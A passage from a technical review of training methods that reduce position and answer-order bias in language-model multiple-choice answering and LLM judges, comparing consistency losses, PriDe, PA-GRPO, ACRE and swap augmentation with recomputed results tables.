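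| Probability of X in the two orders | Consistency term | Weighted entropy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (before training) | 0.572 | 0.050 | 0.622 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 (the average) | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (no preference) | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The entropy term gives an indifferent judge only a slightly higher loss than a confident one. Going from the starting point to complete indifference would still remove almost nine tenths of the loss. The weight of 0.1 may therefore be too small to keep a model from reaching equal probabilities if it can do so easily.

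Near-certainty has a lower loss than the average itself, so the training favors moving past 0.75. Suppose that responses with an averaged probability of 0.75 are better three times out of four. A judge that assigns 0.99 to all of them picks the same winners, but its expected log loss rises from 0.56 to 1.16. Anyone who uses the probabilities, for example to send doubtful cases to a person, would be worse off. Guda and colleagues don't test for this. A distilled student's loss is lowest at exactly 0.75, so distillation doesn't push it toward near-certainty.

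The main danger is in the last row of the table, where a judge that is nearly certain of the wrong response gets the same loss as one that is nearly certain of the right one.

### Steadier probabilities, uneven accuracy

Guda and colleagues trained and tested models on four datasets: ARC-Challenge, QASC, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and TeleQnA (telecommunications). They report relative changes, not percentage points, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The Permutation Bias Metric fell by 59%, the fluctuation rate by 53%, and the standard deviation of accuracy across orderings by 28%. Accuracy rose by 20%. CKLD, the mismatch between the letters a model picks and the letters in the answer key, rose by 93%.

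These averages hide a lot. The appendix lists the scores before and after training, here for Qwen and Llama:

| Model and dataset | Bias metric | Fluctuation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 0.027 → 0.015 | 20% → 19% | 80.4% → 80.8% |
| Qwen, TeleQnA | 0.021 → 0.018 | 59% → 61% | 54.6% → 54.4% |
| Qwen, MedMCQA | 0.058 → 0.036 | 90% → 90% | 48.1% → 48.0% |
| Qwen, QASC | 0.011 → 0.003 | 21% → 12% | 89.5% → 97.0% |
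| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 0.0091 → 0.0034 | 52% → 14% | 51.8% → 53.4% |
| Llama, TeleQnA | 0.0053 → 0.0002 | 56% → 33% | 45.4% → 38.3% |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 0.0167 → 0.0000 | 81% → 21% | 37.0% → 32.1% |
| Llama, QASC | 0.0046 → 0.0026 | 65% → 13% | 48.9% → 95.1% |

The bias metric fell in all eight cases, as expected, because the training target is so close to it. Accuracy rose in four cases and fell in four, with a median change of about zero. Both models improved a great deal on QASC, but Llama lost nearly five points on MedMCQA, a drop too large to be chance with 4,183 test questions.

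Llama's MedMCQA result looks like the failure that the entropy term was supposed to prevent. The bias metric rounds to 0.0000, so the probabilities hardly moved with the order, yet 21% of the answers still changed. This can happen only if the leading options on those questions were within a couple of percentage points of each other, so that a tiny shift changed which one ranked first. The model seems to have become consistent partly by giving the leading options nearly equal probabilities. TeleQnA shows a similar pattern, with a metric of 0.0002, 33% of answers changing, and lower accuracy.

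Qwen's probabilities became steadier on TeleQnA and MedMCQA, but its answers changed no less often. Its fluctuation rates are doubtful, however. In the same table, node pruning cuts the rate on MedMCQA from 90% to 24% without changing the bias metric, which is hard to believe.

Training raised Llama's accuracy on QASC by 46 points to 95.1% without using any correct answers, well above the 83.7% from averaging the original model's answers. Improvement in the target during training could explain this, since each step brings single answers closer to the average and a better model then produces a better average. But much of the gain probably came from removing a fixed preference for each symbol. PriDe, which does only that, raised Llama's accuracy on QASC by 38 points to 87.2%.

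CKLD's average rise of 93% comes from one case, Qwen on MedMCQA, where the score increased thirteenfold, but only from 0.0006 to 0.0082. Without this case, CKLD would have fallen by 13% on average.

### Conflicting scores for Phi-2

The reported results for Phi-2 are inconsistent. One table in the appendix shows small changes after training. On ARC-Challenge, the bias metric falls from 0.0269 to 0.0214 and accuracy rises from 55.2% to 55.9%. The tables on transfer between datasets repeat the result for training and testing on the same dataset, but they list the metric as 0.0148 and accuracy as 75.5%. Another table lists an accuracy of 65.0% for the adapter trained and tested on ARC-Challenge.

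The published averages match the larger gains. Recalculating them with the smaller ones gives a much weaker result:

| Average change over 12 cases | As published | With the smaller Phi-2 gains |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation Bias Metric | −59% | −45% |
| Fluctuation rate | −53% | −26% |
| Spread of accuracy | −28% | −21% |
| Accuracy | +20% | +7% |
| CKLD | +93% | +121% |

In the weaker version, the whole rise in accuracy comes from Llama on QASC. Across the other 11 cases, accuracy falls by just under 1% on average.

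It is unclear which version is right. The 75.5% looks too high, because it is 30 points above Phi-2's order-averaged accuracy on ARC-Challenge, 45.5%. But the smaller gains are odd too, since Phi-2's fluctuation rate barely changes on any dataset while Llama's drops sharply. Phi-2's accuracy on QASC before training also differs, at 63.0% in the main results and 15.8% in the appendix. It seems best to set Phi-2 aside and rely on the other two models, whose bias metric fell by 59% on average and whose fluctuation rate fell by 39%.

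### The comparison with PriDe

Two of the published averages for PriDe are doubtful. According to them, PriDe improved accuracy by 42%, twice as much as the adapter did, but raised the Permutation Bias Metric by 188%. This would mean that a method meant to reduce order dependence made answers far more accurate and far less consistent.

In the appendix's raw scores, PriDe raises accuracy by only about 4% on average, and nearly all of that gain comes from Llama on QASC. In an independent test, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, applied PriDe to a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had trained to choose from lists, and the model's average accuracy over seven datasets stayed at 67.9%.

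The reported rise in the bias metric is also suspicious. PriDe's score for Qwen on ARC-Challenge is 0.163, close to the 0.1875 that a model would score if it always picked the same letter with complete certainty. But Qwen with PriDe was still 80% accurate, and its accuracy varied by less than a point across orderings. A model that accurate can't score much above 0.09 if its probabilities add up to 1. One possible cause is that the probabilities weren't rescaled after being divided by the prior.

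PriDe may still make some models less consistent. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every tested ordering, and PriDe widened it from 10.4 to 12.5 points. Most of the widening occurred on the three smallest datasets, which had few questions for estimating the prior. So the adapter is probably the better choice for consistency, and the evidence that PriDe beats it on accuracy is weak.

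### Learning from a target that is sometimes wrong

Llama-2's order-averaged answers were right on 68.3% of RACE++ test questions. If the model did about as well on the training questions, nearly a third of the student's targets favoured a wrong option. Whether these errors harm the student depends on what kind they are.

A small student can learn only what follows a pattern, so it can't memorise thousands of unrelated errors and apply them to new questions. If the teacher's right answers follow a pattern and its mistakes don't, the student may end up better than the teacher. This may explain the fluency results, where seven of the eight RoBERTa and DeBERTa students beat the averaged FlanT5-11B. But the test covers only 20 source texts, and no student beat the averaged teacher on the other three qualities.

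The student still learns the teacher's systematic mistakes. If a teacher favors longer summaries whatever their order, its averaged answer will too, and so will the student. Training on the teacher's probabilities offers some protection. If the teacher gives a wrong option 0.40 and the right one 0.35, the student learns to give them similarly close probabilities. The entropy term in Guda and colleagues' loss works against this because it rewards the model for turning a narrow lead into near-certainty.

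Models get some questions wrong however the options are ordered. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested models that process video and sound together on six-option questions, with three shuffles of each. On questions designed to mislead them, the models failed to give the right answer in any shuffle 75% to 95% of the time. Averaging could correct only those where the right option was a close second in each shuffle, as "heat" was in three of the four radiator prompts.

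One could instead discard the questions on which the model's answer changes with the order. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) does this when it uses a language model to label which of two pieces of music is better, keeping a label only if the model prefers the same piece in both orders. The judge in the section on accuracy was right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and inconsistent on the remaining 20%. Filtering raises its share of correct labels from 70% to 75% (60 out of 80). But it also discards every pair on which order changed the verdict, and a model could learn to ignore order from those pairs. Averaging keeps them, usually with probabilities closer to even.

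Averaging over answer orders also helps a larger or better-trained model less. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy depended heavily on the position of the right answer in Qwen3-1.7B but much less in larger models. Liu and colleagues had already trained their model on data with right answers spread evenly across positions, and averaging over eight random orderings raised its accuracy only from 67.9% to 68.7%. The large gains on QASC came from 3-billion-parameter models without such training.

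Neither loss shows whether a model is settling on wrong answers, so some labelled questions are still needed as a check. Judged by the bias metric alone, the Llama run on MedMCQA would have looked the most successful. A small labelled set would have revealed the problem, since with 1,000 questions the standard error of an accuracy of about 35% is 1.5 points.

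## Reinforcement learning over groups of reordered questions

Guda and colleagues' loss doesn't use the correct answers, so it can leave a model consistently choosing wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can reward both correct answers and agreement between orderings. It also suits models that write out their reasoning before answering, because it needs only their final choice, not a probability for every letter.

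PA-GRPO (permutation-aware GRPO) does this for both multiple-choice questions and pairs of responses. It comes from the 2026 reinforcement-learning paper by Zheng and colleagues. (PriDe is the work of a different team, whose first author is another Zheng.)

### How GRPO works

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, say eight. A rule gives each answer a reward r, such as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is the distance of its reward from the group's average, in standard deviations:

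$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Right answers then have an advantage of +0.58 and wrong ones −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. It does this by maximising the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

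minus a KL penalty, where ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range. If ε is 0.2, the model gains nothing by making a good answer more than 20% more probable in one round.

A judge that always picks A gets all eight answers right when the better response comes first and all eight wrong when it comes second. In both groups every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. Neither prompt gives GRPO a training signal, even though the judge's verdict depends entirely on the order.

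GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it does not specifically penalize a model for succeeding in one ordering and failing in another. Zheng and colleagues call this permutation-blindness. Plain GRPO can still discourage such flips indirectly. A judge comparing two responses can be right in both orders only if it picks the same response each time, so rewarding correct answers in both orders also trains consistency, as long as the judge is sometimes right in each order.

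### Adding a reward for agreement

PA-GRPO starts by reordering the options in each training question. For questions with four options, it uses five orderings: the four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) and the reverse (DCBA). Option B comes directly after option A in three of the four rotations, and the reverse breaks up this pattern. For questions with two options, it uses both orders.

The model writes eight answers per ordering, which makes 40 for a multiple-choice question and 16 for a pair. A lookup table converts each letter back into the content it stood for, because the same letter means different things in different orderings. Each answer's reward is then

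$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{agreement}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy and agreement rewards are each +1 or −1, and the weight λ is normally 1. The length reward is ±0.1, and the format reward is ±0.3.

For pairwise comparisons, PA-GRPO matches the first answer in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both answers in a match get +1 for agreement if they chose the same response and −1 if they didn't. For multiple choice, PA-GRPO finds the option content chosen most often among all 40 answers. Answers that chose it get +1 and the rest get −1. If two contents tie for most often chosen, every answer gets −1.

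Finally, PA-GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation over all 16 or 40 answers instead of separately for each ordering. The judge that always picks A would now receive positive advantages for its correct answers and negative ones for its wrong answers.

This example uses a smaller group, with four answers per order. Response X is better than Y, and the judge leans towards A. In each cell, the value before the slash is for X at A, and the value after it is for X at B. The example leaves out the length and format rewards.

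| Matched answers | Letters | Contents | PA-GRPO reward | PA-GRPO advantage | Plain GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A / A | X / Y | 0 / −2 | 0 / −1.41 | +0.58 / −0.58 |
| 2 | A / A | X / Y | 0 / −2 | 0 / −1.41 | +0.58 / −0.58 |
| 3 | A / B | X / X | +2 / +2 | +1.41 / +1.41 | +0.58 / +1.73 |
| 4 | B / A | Y / Y | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −1.73 / −0.58 |

PA-GRPO reinforces only the third match, where the judge chose X in both orders. It no longer rewards picking X when the judge picked Y in the other order, which is desirable if those correct answers came from a preference for A. But it also stops discouraging the fourth match, where the judge chose the worse response in both orders, because the reward for agreeing cancels the penalty for being wrong.

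### When agreement outweighs accuracy

A weight of 1 turns out to be a critical value. Suppose the judge is right with probability q in the other order. In this order, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one, on average, by

$$2 + 2\lambda(2q-1)$$

With λ = 1 this equals 4q, so right answers keep an advantage unless the judge is always wrong in the other order. With λ = 2 it equals 8q − 2, which is negative when q is below 25%. Training would then favour the wrong response in both orders on the pairs the judge most often gets wrong.

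Multiple choice works similarly. Suppose 24 of the 40 answers to the radiator question are "light", 12 are "heat" and 4 are "solar". With λ = 1, "light" gets −1 for accuracy and +1 for agreement, while "heat" gets +1 and −1. Both total zero, so both get an advantage of +0.33, while "solar" gets −3. Training makes "solar" less likely but does not favour "heat" over "light". With λ = 2, it would favour "light", the wrong answer.

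When the main rewards cancel like this, the length and format rewards determine which answers the training favours. *EFRame* (2025) describes a related problem in ordinary GRPO. If every answer in a group is wrong, a side reward for length can dominate the advantages, so the model learns to produce short wrong answers.

The choice of training questions gives some protection. Zheng and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' responses, and questions from MMLU's training set. They kept only those that Llama-3.1-8B, before their training, answered inconsistently when they reordered the answers. This removed the questions that Llama got wrong in every ordering they tried, where an agreement reward could do the most harm. But they used only Llama's answers to filter the questions, and they also trained two Qwen models.

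### Most of the gain doesn't come from the agreement reward

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with LoRA. They tested the models as judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench, PreferenceBench and RewardBench, and on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, GPQA (graduate-level science) and TinyMMLU (a small sample of MMLU). They tested every pair in both orders and every four-option question in all 24 orders.

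These are the results for Llama on MT-Bench, a set of responses to conversational requests. The last column, consistency minus consistent accuracy, is the share of pairs where the judge gave the same wrong verdict twice.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 59.6% | 25.2% | 22.2% | 3.0% |
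| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.7% | 68.2% | 58.0% | 10.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 75.7% | 80.6% | 65.4% | 15.2% |
| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 75.1% | 85.5% | 69.3% | 16.2% |
| PA-GRPO, reasoning first | 77.6% | 88.0% | 71.7% | 16.3% |

The paper's main comparison is between the untrained model answering directly and the PA-GRPO model reasoning first. Consistency is 62.8 points higher for the second, but letting the untrained model reason before answering accounts for 43.0 of those points. Plain GRPO, whose sample answers also contain reasoning, adds another 12.4, and PA-GRPO's changes add the last 7.4. Accuracy rises by 9.1, 7.0 and 1.9 points over the same three steps.

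Training makes a bigger difference when the model has to answer without reasoning first. PA-GRPO raised consistency from 25.2% to 85.5% in this case, so a trained judge can skip the reasoning and still be more consistent than an untrained judge that reasons. Without a matching result for plain GRPO, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the agreement reward.

"Plain GRPO" is also a stronger baseline than its name suggests. According to the paper's appendix, it used the same reordered prompts, reward design and training budget as PA-GRPO, but treated each reordered prompt as a separate question. Its gains include whatever the model learned from shuffled data. Zheng and colleagues didn't train a model on a single ordering for comparison, so their results don't show how much the shuffling contributed.

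Plain GRPO nearly removed the judge's preference for one letter. With two options, RStd is half the gap between the judge's accuracy when the first letter is correct and its accuracy when the second is. The untrained Llama, answering directly, had an RStd of 0.364 on MT-Bench, which is a gap of 73 percentage points. The gap was 7 points after plain GRPO and 4 after PA-GRPO.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain GRPO slightly lowered the consistency of Llama-3.2-3B, from 89.0% to 88.2% on questions about reordered documents and from 56.8% to 55.7% on maths problems with reordered examples. In *ConsistRM* (2026), ordinary training raised a judge's order consistency by 1.4 points, while the paper's consistency-based method raised it by 5.3. The effect on Llama in MT-Bench may be large partly because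 the untrained model did so badly there.

### Where the flipping pairs went

After training, Llama judged 16.3% of MT-Bench pairs wrongly in both orders, up from 3.0%, yet its accuracy rose by 18 points. The share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order fell from 74.8% to 12.0%. In net terms, 49.5 points of that 62.8-point drop were pairs that became right in both orders, and 13.3 points were pairs that became wrong in both. Since a pair with changing verdicts counts as half right, accuracy should have risen by (49.5 − 13.3)/2, or 18.1 points, which matches the reported gain.

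PA-GRPO's advantage over plain GRPO looks quite different on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety:

| Change from plain GRPO to PA-GRPO (Llama) | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | +7.4 points | +5.8 points |
| Right in both orders | +6.3 | +0.8 |
| Wrong in both orders | +1.1 | +5.0 |

The additional consistency consisted mostly of right verdicts on MT-Bench but mostly of repeated mistakes on RewardBench. This explains why PA-GRPO was less accurate on RewardBench (71.0%) than PIF (73.7%), the supervised method that trains on wrong pairings of letters and contents, even though PA-GRPO was more consistent (82.7% against 76.7%). The two judges were right in both orders about equally often, on 62.3% of pairs for PA-GRPO and 62.0% for PIF. PIF's judge flipped on more of the remaining pairs, and each flipped pair earned half credit.

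### The low scores on JudgeBench

JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell which of two responses to a difficult question is correct. The untrained Llama scored 35.0% when it answered directly and 39.0% when it reasoned first. Because the test uses both orders, always picking A would score 50%, the same as guessing, so position bias alone can't explain scores this low.

The same model did much better in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with an accuracy of 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other, an average of 55%. *J1* used a different prompt and only pairs of responses from GPT-4o, but the 20-point gap between the two studies suggests that many replies in Zheng and colleagues' test contained no readable verdict and counted as wrong.

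The MT-Bench results for the untrained model with reasoning suggest the same thing. It was right in both orders on 58.0% of pairs and inconsistent on 31.8%. If one of the two verdicts had been right on every inconsistent pair, its accuracy would have been 73.9%, but it was 68.7%. The difference implies that on about 10% of pairs the two verdicts differed and neither was right. Since there were only two responses to choose from, at least one reply on each of those pairs must have been unusable.

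PA-GRPO explicitly rewards the correct format, and any training on this task would teach the model to state a clear A or B. Part of the improvement over the untrained model therefore probably comes from better formatting, not better judgement or less bias. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many replies were unusable, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Some of the trained models' reported accuracies on JudgeBench are impossibly high given their other scores. Llama with PA-GRPO scored 57.1%, but its consistency (58.3%) and consistent accuracy (32.4%) allow at most 53.3%. Unusable replies can't explain this, because they would lower accuracy. PIF's reported lead over PA-GRPO with Qwen3-32B (62.2% to 59.4%) has the same problem, because PIF's other scores allow an accuracy of at most 52.7%. On consistent accuracy, PA-GRPO scored 43.4%, higher than PIF (36.9%) but lower than plain GRPO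 (45.1%).

### Gains across models and benchmarks

PA-GRPO was more consistent than plain GRPO in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Consistency rose by an average of 3.4 points for Llama, 5.7 for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 for Qwen3-32B, which had less inconsistency to remove. Accuracy rose in 16 of 17 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.9 points. These comparisons exclude JudgeBench and the plain GRPO result for Qwen3-8B on TinyMMLU, which is listed as 56.6% although its other scores imply at least 59.7%.

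PA-GRPO's gain can look larger in consistent accuracy, which amounts to a majority vote for multiple choice, than in average accuracy. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B's consistent accuracy rose from 43.8% with plain GRPO to 56.7% with PA-GRPO, but its average accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 42.3%.

PA-GRPO's overall lead over PIF may also depend on the answer format. The paper doesn't say whether the PIF models reasoned before answering. If Llama with PIF answered directly, its MT-Bench result should be compared with PA-GRPO's direct answers, and the two had nearly equal accuracy (76.1% and 75.1%). PA-GRPO was still far ahead on ARC-Challenge, with 86.5% against 73.3%, and on PreferenceBench, where PIF fell to 54.3%.

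### What the two changes contribute

To separate the agreement reward from the pooled advantage, Zheng and colleagues added each to plain GRPO on its own. These are the average changes for Llama, in percentage points, over the six benchmarks other than JudgeBench:

| Added to plain GRPO | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reward | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Pooled advantage | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Both | +1.6 | +3.6 |

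The agreement reward made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate, as one would expect if it sometimes reinforces shared mistakes. The combination produced a larger improvement than the separate effects of its parts added together. These effects are small, though, and the paper gives no margins of error.

Results from varying λ, the weight of the agreement reward, support the calculation above. When λ rose from 1 to 2, accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, by 0.9 points on average. Consistency, which the reward is meant to increase, rose on three benchmarks and fell on four. On MT-Bench, the consistently wrong share rose from 16.3% to 18.1%. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 left accuracy about the same but reduced consistency on every benchmark.

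Using more orderings helped only slightly. Five orderings did better than the four rotations alone. Training on all 24 instead of five raised consistent accuracy on TinyMMLU from 75.0% to 77.0%, a gain of two questions out of 100, but it requires 192 answers per question instead of 40. Every consistent accuracy reported for TinyMMLU is a whole percentage, which is what a single run on 100 questions would produce, but the paper describes its results as averages over three runs.

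### Does pooling the advantage help?

An earlier study found almost no benefit from a pooled advantage on its own. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with 16 answers in each order. Their method, EIS-GRPO, adds two advantages together: one compares an answer with all 32 answers, and the other compares it with the 16 in the same order. On 1,483 pairs that required reasoning, the results were:

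| Training | Consistent accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Pooled advantage only | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| Plain GRPO, balanced data | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Both advantages (EIS-GRPO) | 45.0% | 80.5% |

Xu and colleagues explain the failure with an example. In the order that the judge handles well, 12 answers receive a reward of 1.5 and 4 receive a reward of 1. In the other order, 4 answers receive a reward of 1 and 12 receive zero. Comparing answers only within this weaker order gives its best four an advantage of 1.73. Pooling the two orders cuts that advantage to 0.28, because the rewards in the easier order raise the average, so training only weakly reinforces the judge's best answers in the order where it most needs to improve.

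A more general argument also suggests that pooling won't help much. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. Adding the same constant to every answer's advantage therefore has no effect on average. Subtracting a pooled mean instead of a separate mean for each ordering mainly changes how noisy each training step is, and dividing by a pooled standard deviation changes how much weight each ordering gets. Neither change rewards the model for giving the same answer across orderings. This fits the small effect in Zheng and colleagues' ablation, but it doesn't explain why pooling did so much worse than plain GRPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

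Chu and colleagues' method, DGAO, raises a similar question. It trains on eight orderings of each prompt and combines an advantage for the whole group with one for the individual answer:

$$A = \alpha\,(\bar R_{\text{group}} - \bar R_{\text{batch}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(R - \bar R_{\text{group}})$$

The first part is meant to reward groups that are stable and right, and the second to reward right answers within a group. But Chu and colleagues set α to 0.5, and the group average then cancels out, leaving

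$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R - \bar R_{\text{batch}})$$

With this setting, DGAO compares each answer with the average of the whole training batch, regardless of which answers belong to the same question. DGAO raised consistency from 89.0% to 89.6% on the document questions and from 56.8% to 58.5% on the maths problems, whereas plain GRPO lowered it. But under the published formula, a reward for stable groups can't explain the increase.

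### Other ways to reward agreement

Several methods give less credit than PA-GRPO for agreeing on a wrong answer. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a reward of 1 when the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. *MJ1* (2026) uses a similar reward for a judge that compares responses about images. For pairs, this reward pushes a model in the same direction on average as PA-GRPO with λ = 1. Under both, a right answer's expected reward exceeds a wrong answer's by an amount proportional to q, the chance of being right in the other order. If a judge is always wrong in one order, neither method encourages it to be right in the other.

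Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, avoid this weakness. Their method, ACRE, trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about images and videos. After the model reasons and answers, ACRE shuffles the options and has it answer again with its original reasoning in the prompt. The model generates only a final answer the second time, so training took just 24% longer than plain GRPO.

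ACRE adds a bonus of 1 to the ordinary reward if both answers are right, 0.9 if exactly one is right, and 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice. If the ordinary reward for a right first answer is 1, that answer earns at least 1.9 in total and a wrong one earns at most 0.9, so the bonus can't make a wrong first answer score higher than a right one.

The small bonus for agreeing on a wrong answer seemed to help. On MMVU, a video-understanding test, accuracy was 64.3% with no such bonus, 65.6% with a bonus of 0.3 and 62.9% with a bonus of 0.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small bonus for agreement stabilises learning. Differences of one to three points are only weak evidence that the smaller bonus helps, but the drop at 0.5 resembles the drop in PA-GRPO when λ went from 1 to 2.

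ACRE also raised the share of MMVU questions on which the model kept its answer after the shuffle, from 49.8% with plain GRPO to 74.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the share was 31.4%, and on another video test it was 5.9%, below what random guessing would give with four options. The reasoning often ended with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", and the model apparently repeated that letter even though the shuffle had moved a different option there. The test therefore partly measures whether the reasoning identifies the answer by letter or by content. A model that reasoned again about the shuffled question might have done much better.

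The same idea works for changes other than reordering. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) has a model answer several paraphrases of a question and rewards each answer for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases. Like an agreement reward, a reward based on similarity alone can reinforce wrong answers, because answers that repeat the same mistake also resemble one another.

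## Training judge models to give the same verdict in both orders

Since at least 2023, developers have trained judge models not to favour a response because of its position, often by showing the judge each training pair in both orders. PA-GRPO is one of the newer methods.

### How often judges still change their verdict

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. They first made the summaries about equally long, because the judges otherwise tended to pick the longer one. The judges chose the same position in both orders, and so reversed their verdict, on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt layout. Random guessing would do so on 50%.

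These were hard comparisons between very similar summaries, and the judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) date from 2024 and 2025. The range may be too high for easier pairs or newer models.

The position that judges favoured also depended on the layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first on 7% and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction that assumes judges always favour the first response would therefore make the bias worse in some of these prompts.

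Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate position bias separately from the quality of the responses. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers response X to response Y are

$$2\theta + 2\beta \;\text{ when X comes first,} \qquad 2\theta - 2\beta \;\text{ when X comes second.}$$

Here θ is how much better X seems to the judge, and β is the judge's preference for the first position. The log-odds from one order give only the sum of the two, but subtracting one order's log-odds from the other's leaves 4β. The table shows their estimates for three judges on pairs of news summaries. The third column is calculated from the formula with θ = 0, ignoring ties.

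| Judge | β | First response's share on an even pair | Pairs where first won twice | Pairs where second won twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 24% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | 1% | 1 | 794 |

All three estimates are negative, which means a preference for the second response, although DeepSeek's is too small to distinguish from zero.

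Reasoning models did better in a test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, which put the better response first and then moved it to second place. Qwen3-8B reversed 46% of its correct verdicts after the move, compared with 10% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet and 8% for DeepSeek-R1. But this test detects only a preference for the first response. A judge that strongly favours the second, as Claude-Haiku-4.5 did above, could score almost perfectly, because it would rarely reverse a correct verdict when the better response moved there.

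### Swap augmentation

Swap augmentation adds a copy of each training pair with the order of the two responses reversed and the verdict changed to match. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used it to train judges with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They started from Vicuna, an early open chat model, and trained it on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored, along with GPT-4's explanations of its scores.

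Suppose GPT-4 scored the first answer 10 and the second 1, explaining that Assistant 2's answer was incomplete. In the swapped copy, the answers change places, the scores become 1 and 10, and "Assistant 2" becomes "Assistant 1" in the explanation. This takes a few lines of code and no more queries to GPT-4.

Swapping also keeps the student from learning the position bias of its teacher, GPT-4, which gave the same verdict in both orders on only 86% of the test pairs. With swapped copies in the training data, each GPT-4 verdict appears once in each order, so position no longer predicts the winner. The student still learns from any wrong verdicts that GPT-4's bias produced.

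Zhu and colleagues tested swapping on the 7B judge with 3,500 training examples. The other rows in the table come from separate experiments on the same judge, without swapping. The last two columns group the changed verdicts by the position they favoured.

| Training of the 7B judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Changes favouring first | Changes favouring second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
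| 3,500 examples | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| 3,500 plus swapped copies | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| 3,500, explanation before scores | 75.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| 3,500 with reference answers | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% | 7.2% |

Swapping reduced the number of verdicts that changed with answer order by about a fifth. Of those that remained, 73% favoured the first answer, compared with 75% before. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by 0.6 points, about one standard error on 5,000 test pairs.

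Nearly tripling the number of ordinary examples improved consistency about as much as swapping did, and it improved agreement more. Giving the judge a correct answer for comparison in both training and testing helped even more. A judge that can tell the responses apart seems to rely less on their order. Having the judge explain before scoring barely reduced the number of verdicts that changed with the order, but it evened out the direction of those changes.

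The benefit is less clear with more data. Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 examples to compare plain judges with judges that were trained with swapping and also learned to work with or without reference answers. The added techniques raised consistency by 1.0, 2.0 and 3.4 points in the 7B, 13B and 33B judges, but lowered agreement with GPT-4 by 2.6, 1.5 and 1.0 points when the judges had no reference answer. Swapping may not have caused the lower agreement, because these judges also had to learn a second prompt format.

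In a test by Zhou and colleagues, JudgeLM-7B, which had this training, was no steadier than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model with no special training as a judge. When the better response moved to second place, JudgeLM-7B reversed 31.5% of its correct verdicts and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reversed 30.0%.

### Swapping can improve accuracy more than consistency

A later experiment had a different result. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 268,000 human preferences and 8,504 deliberately difficult pairs. In these pairs, the worse response contained serious errors but had qualities that judges tend to like, such as length or specific detail. They trained the judge with and without swapped copies and tested it on three sets of pairs:

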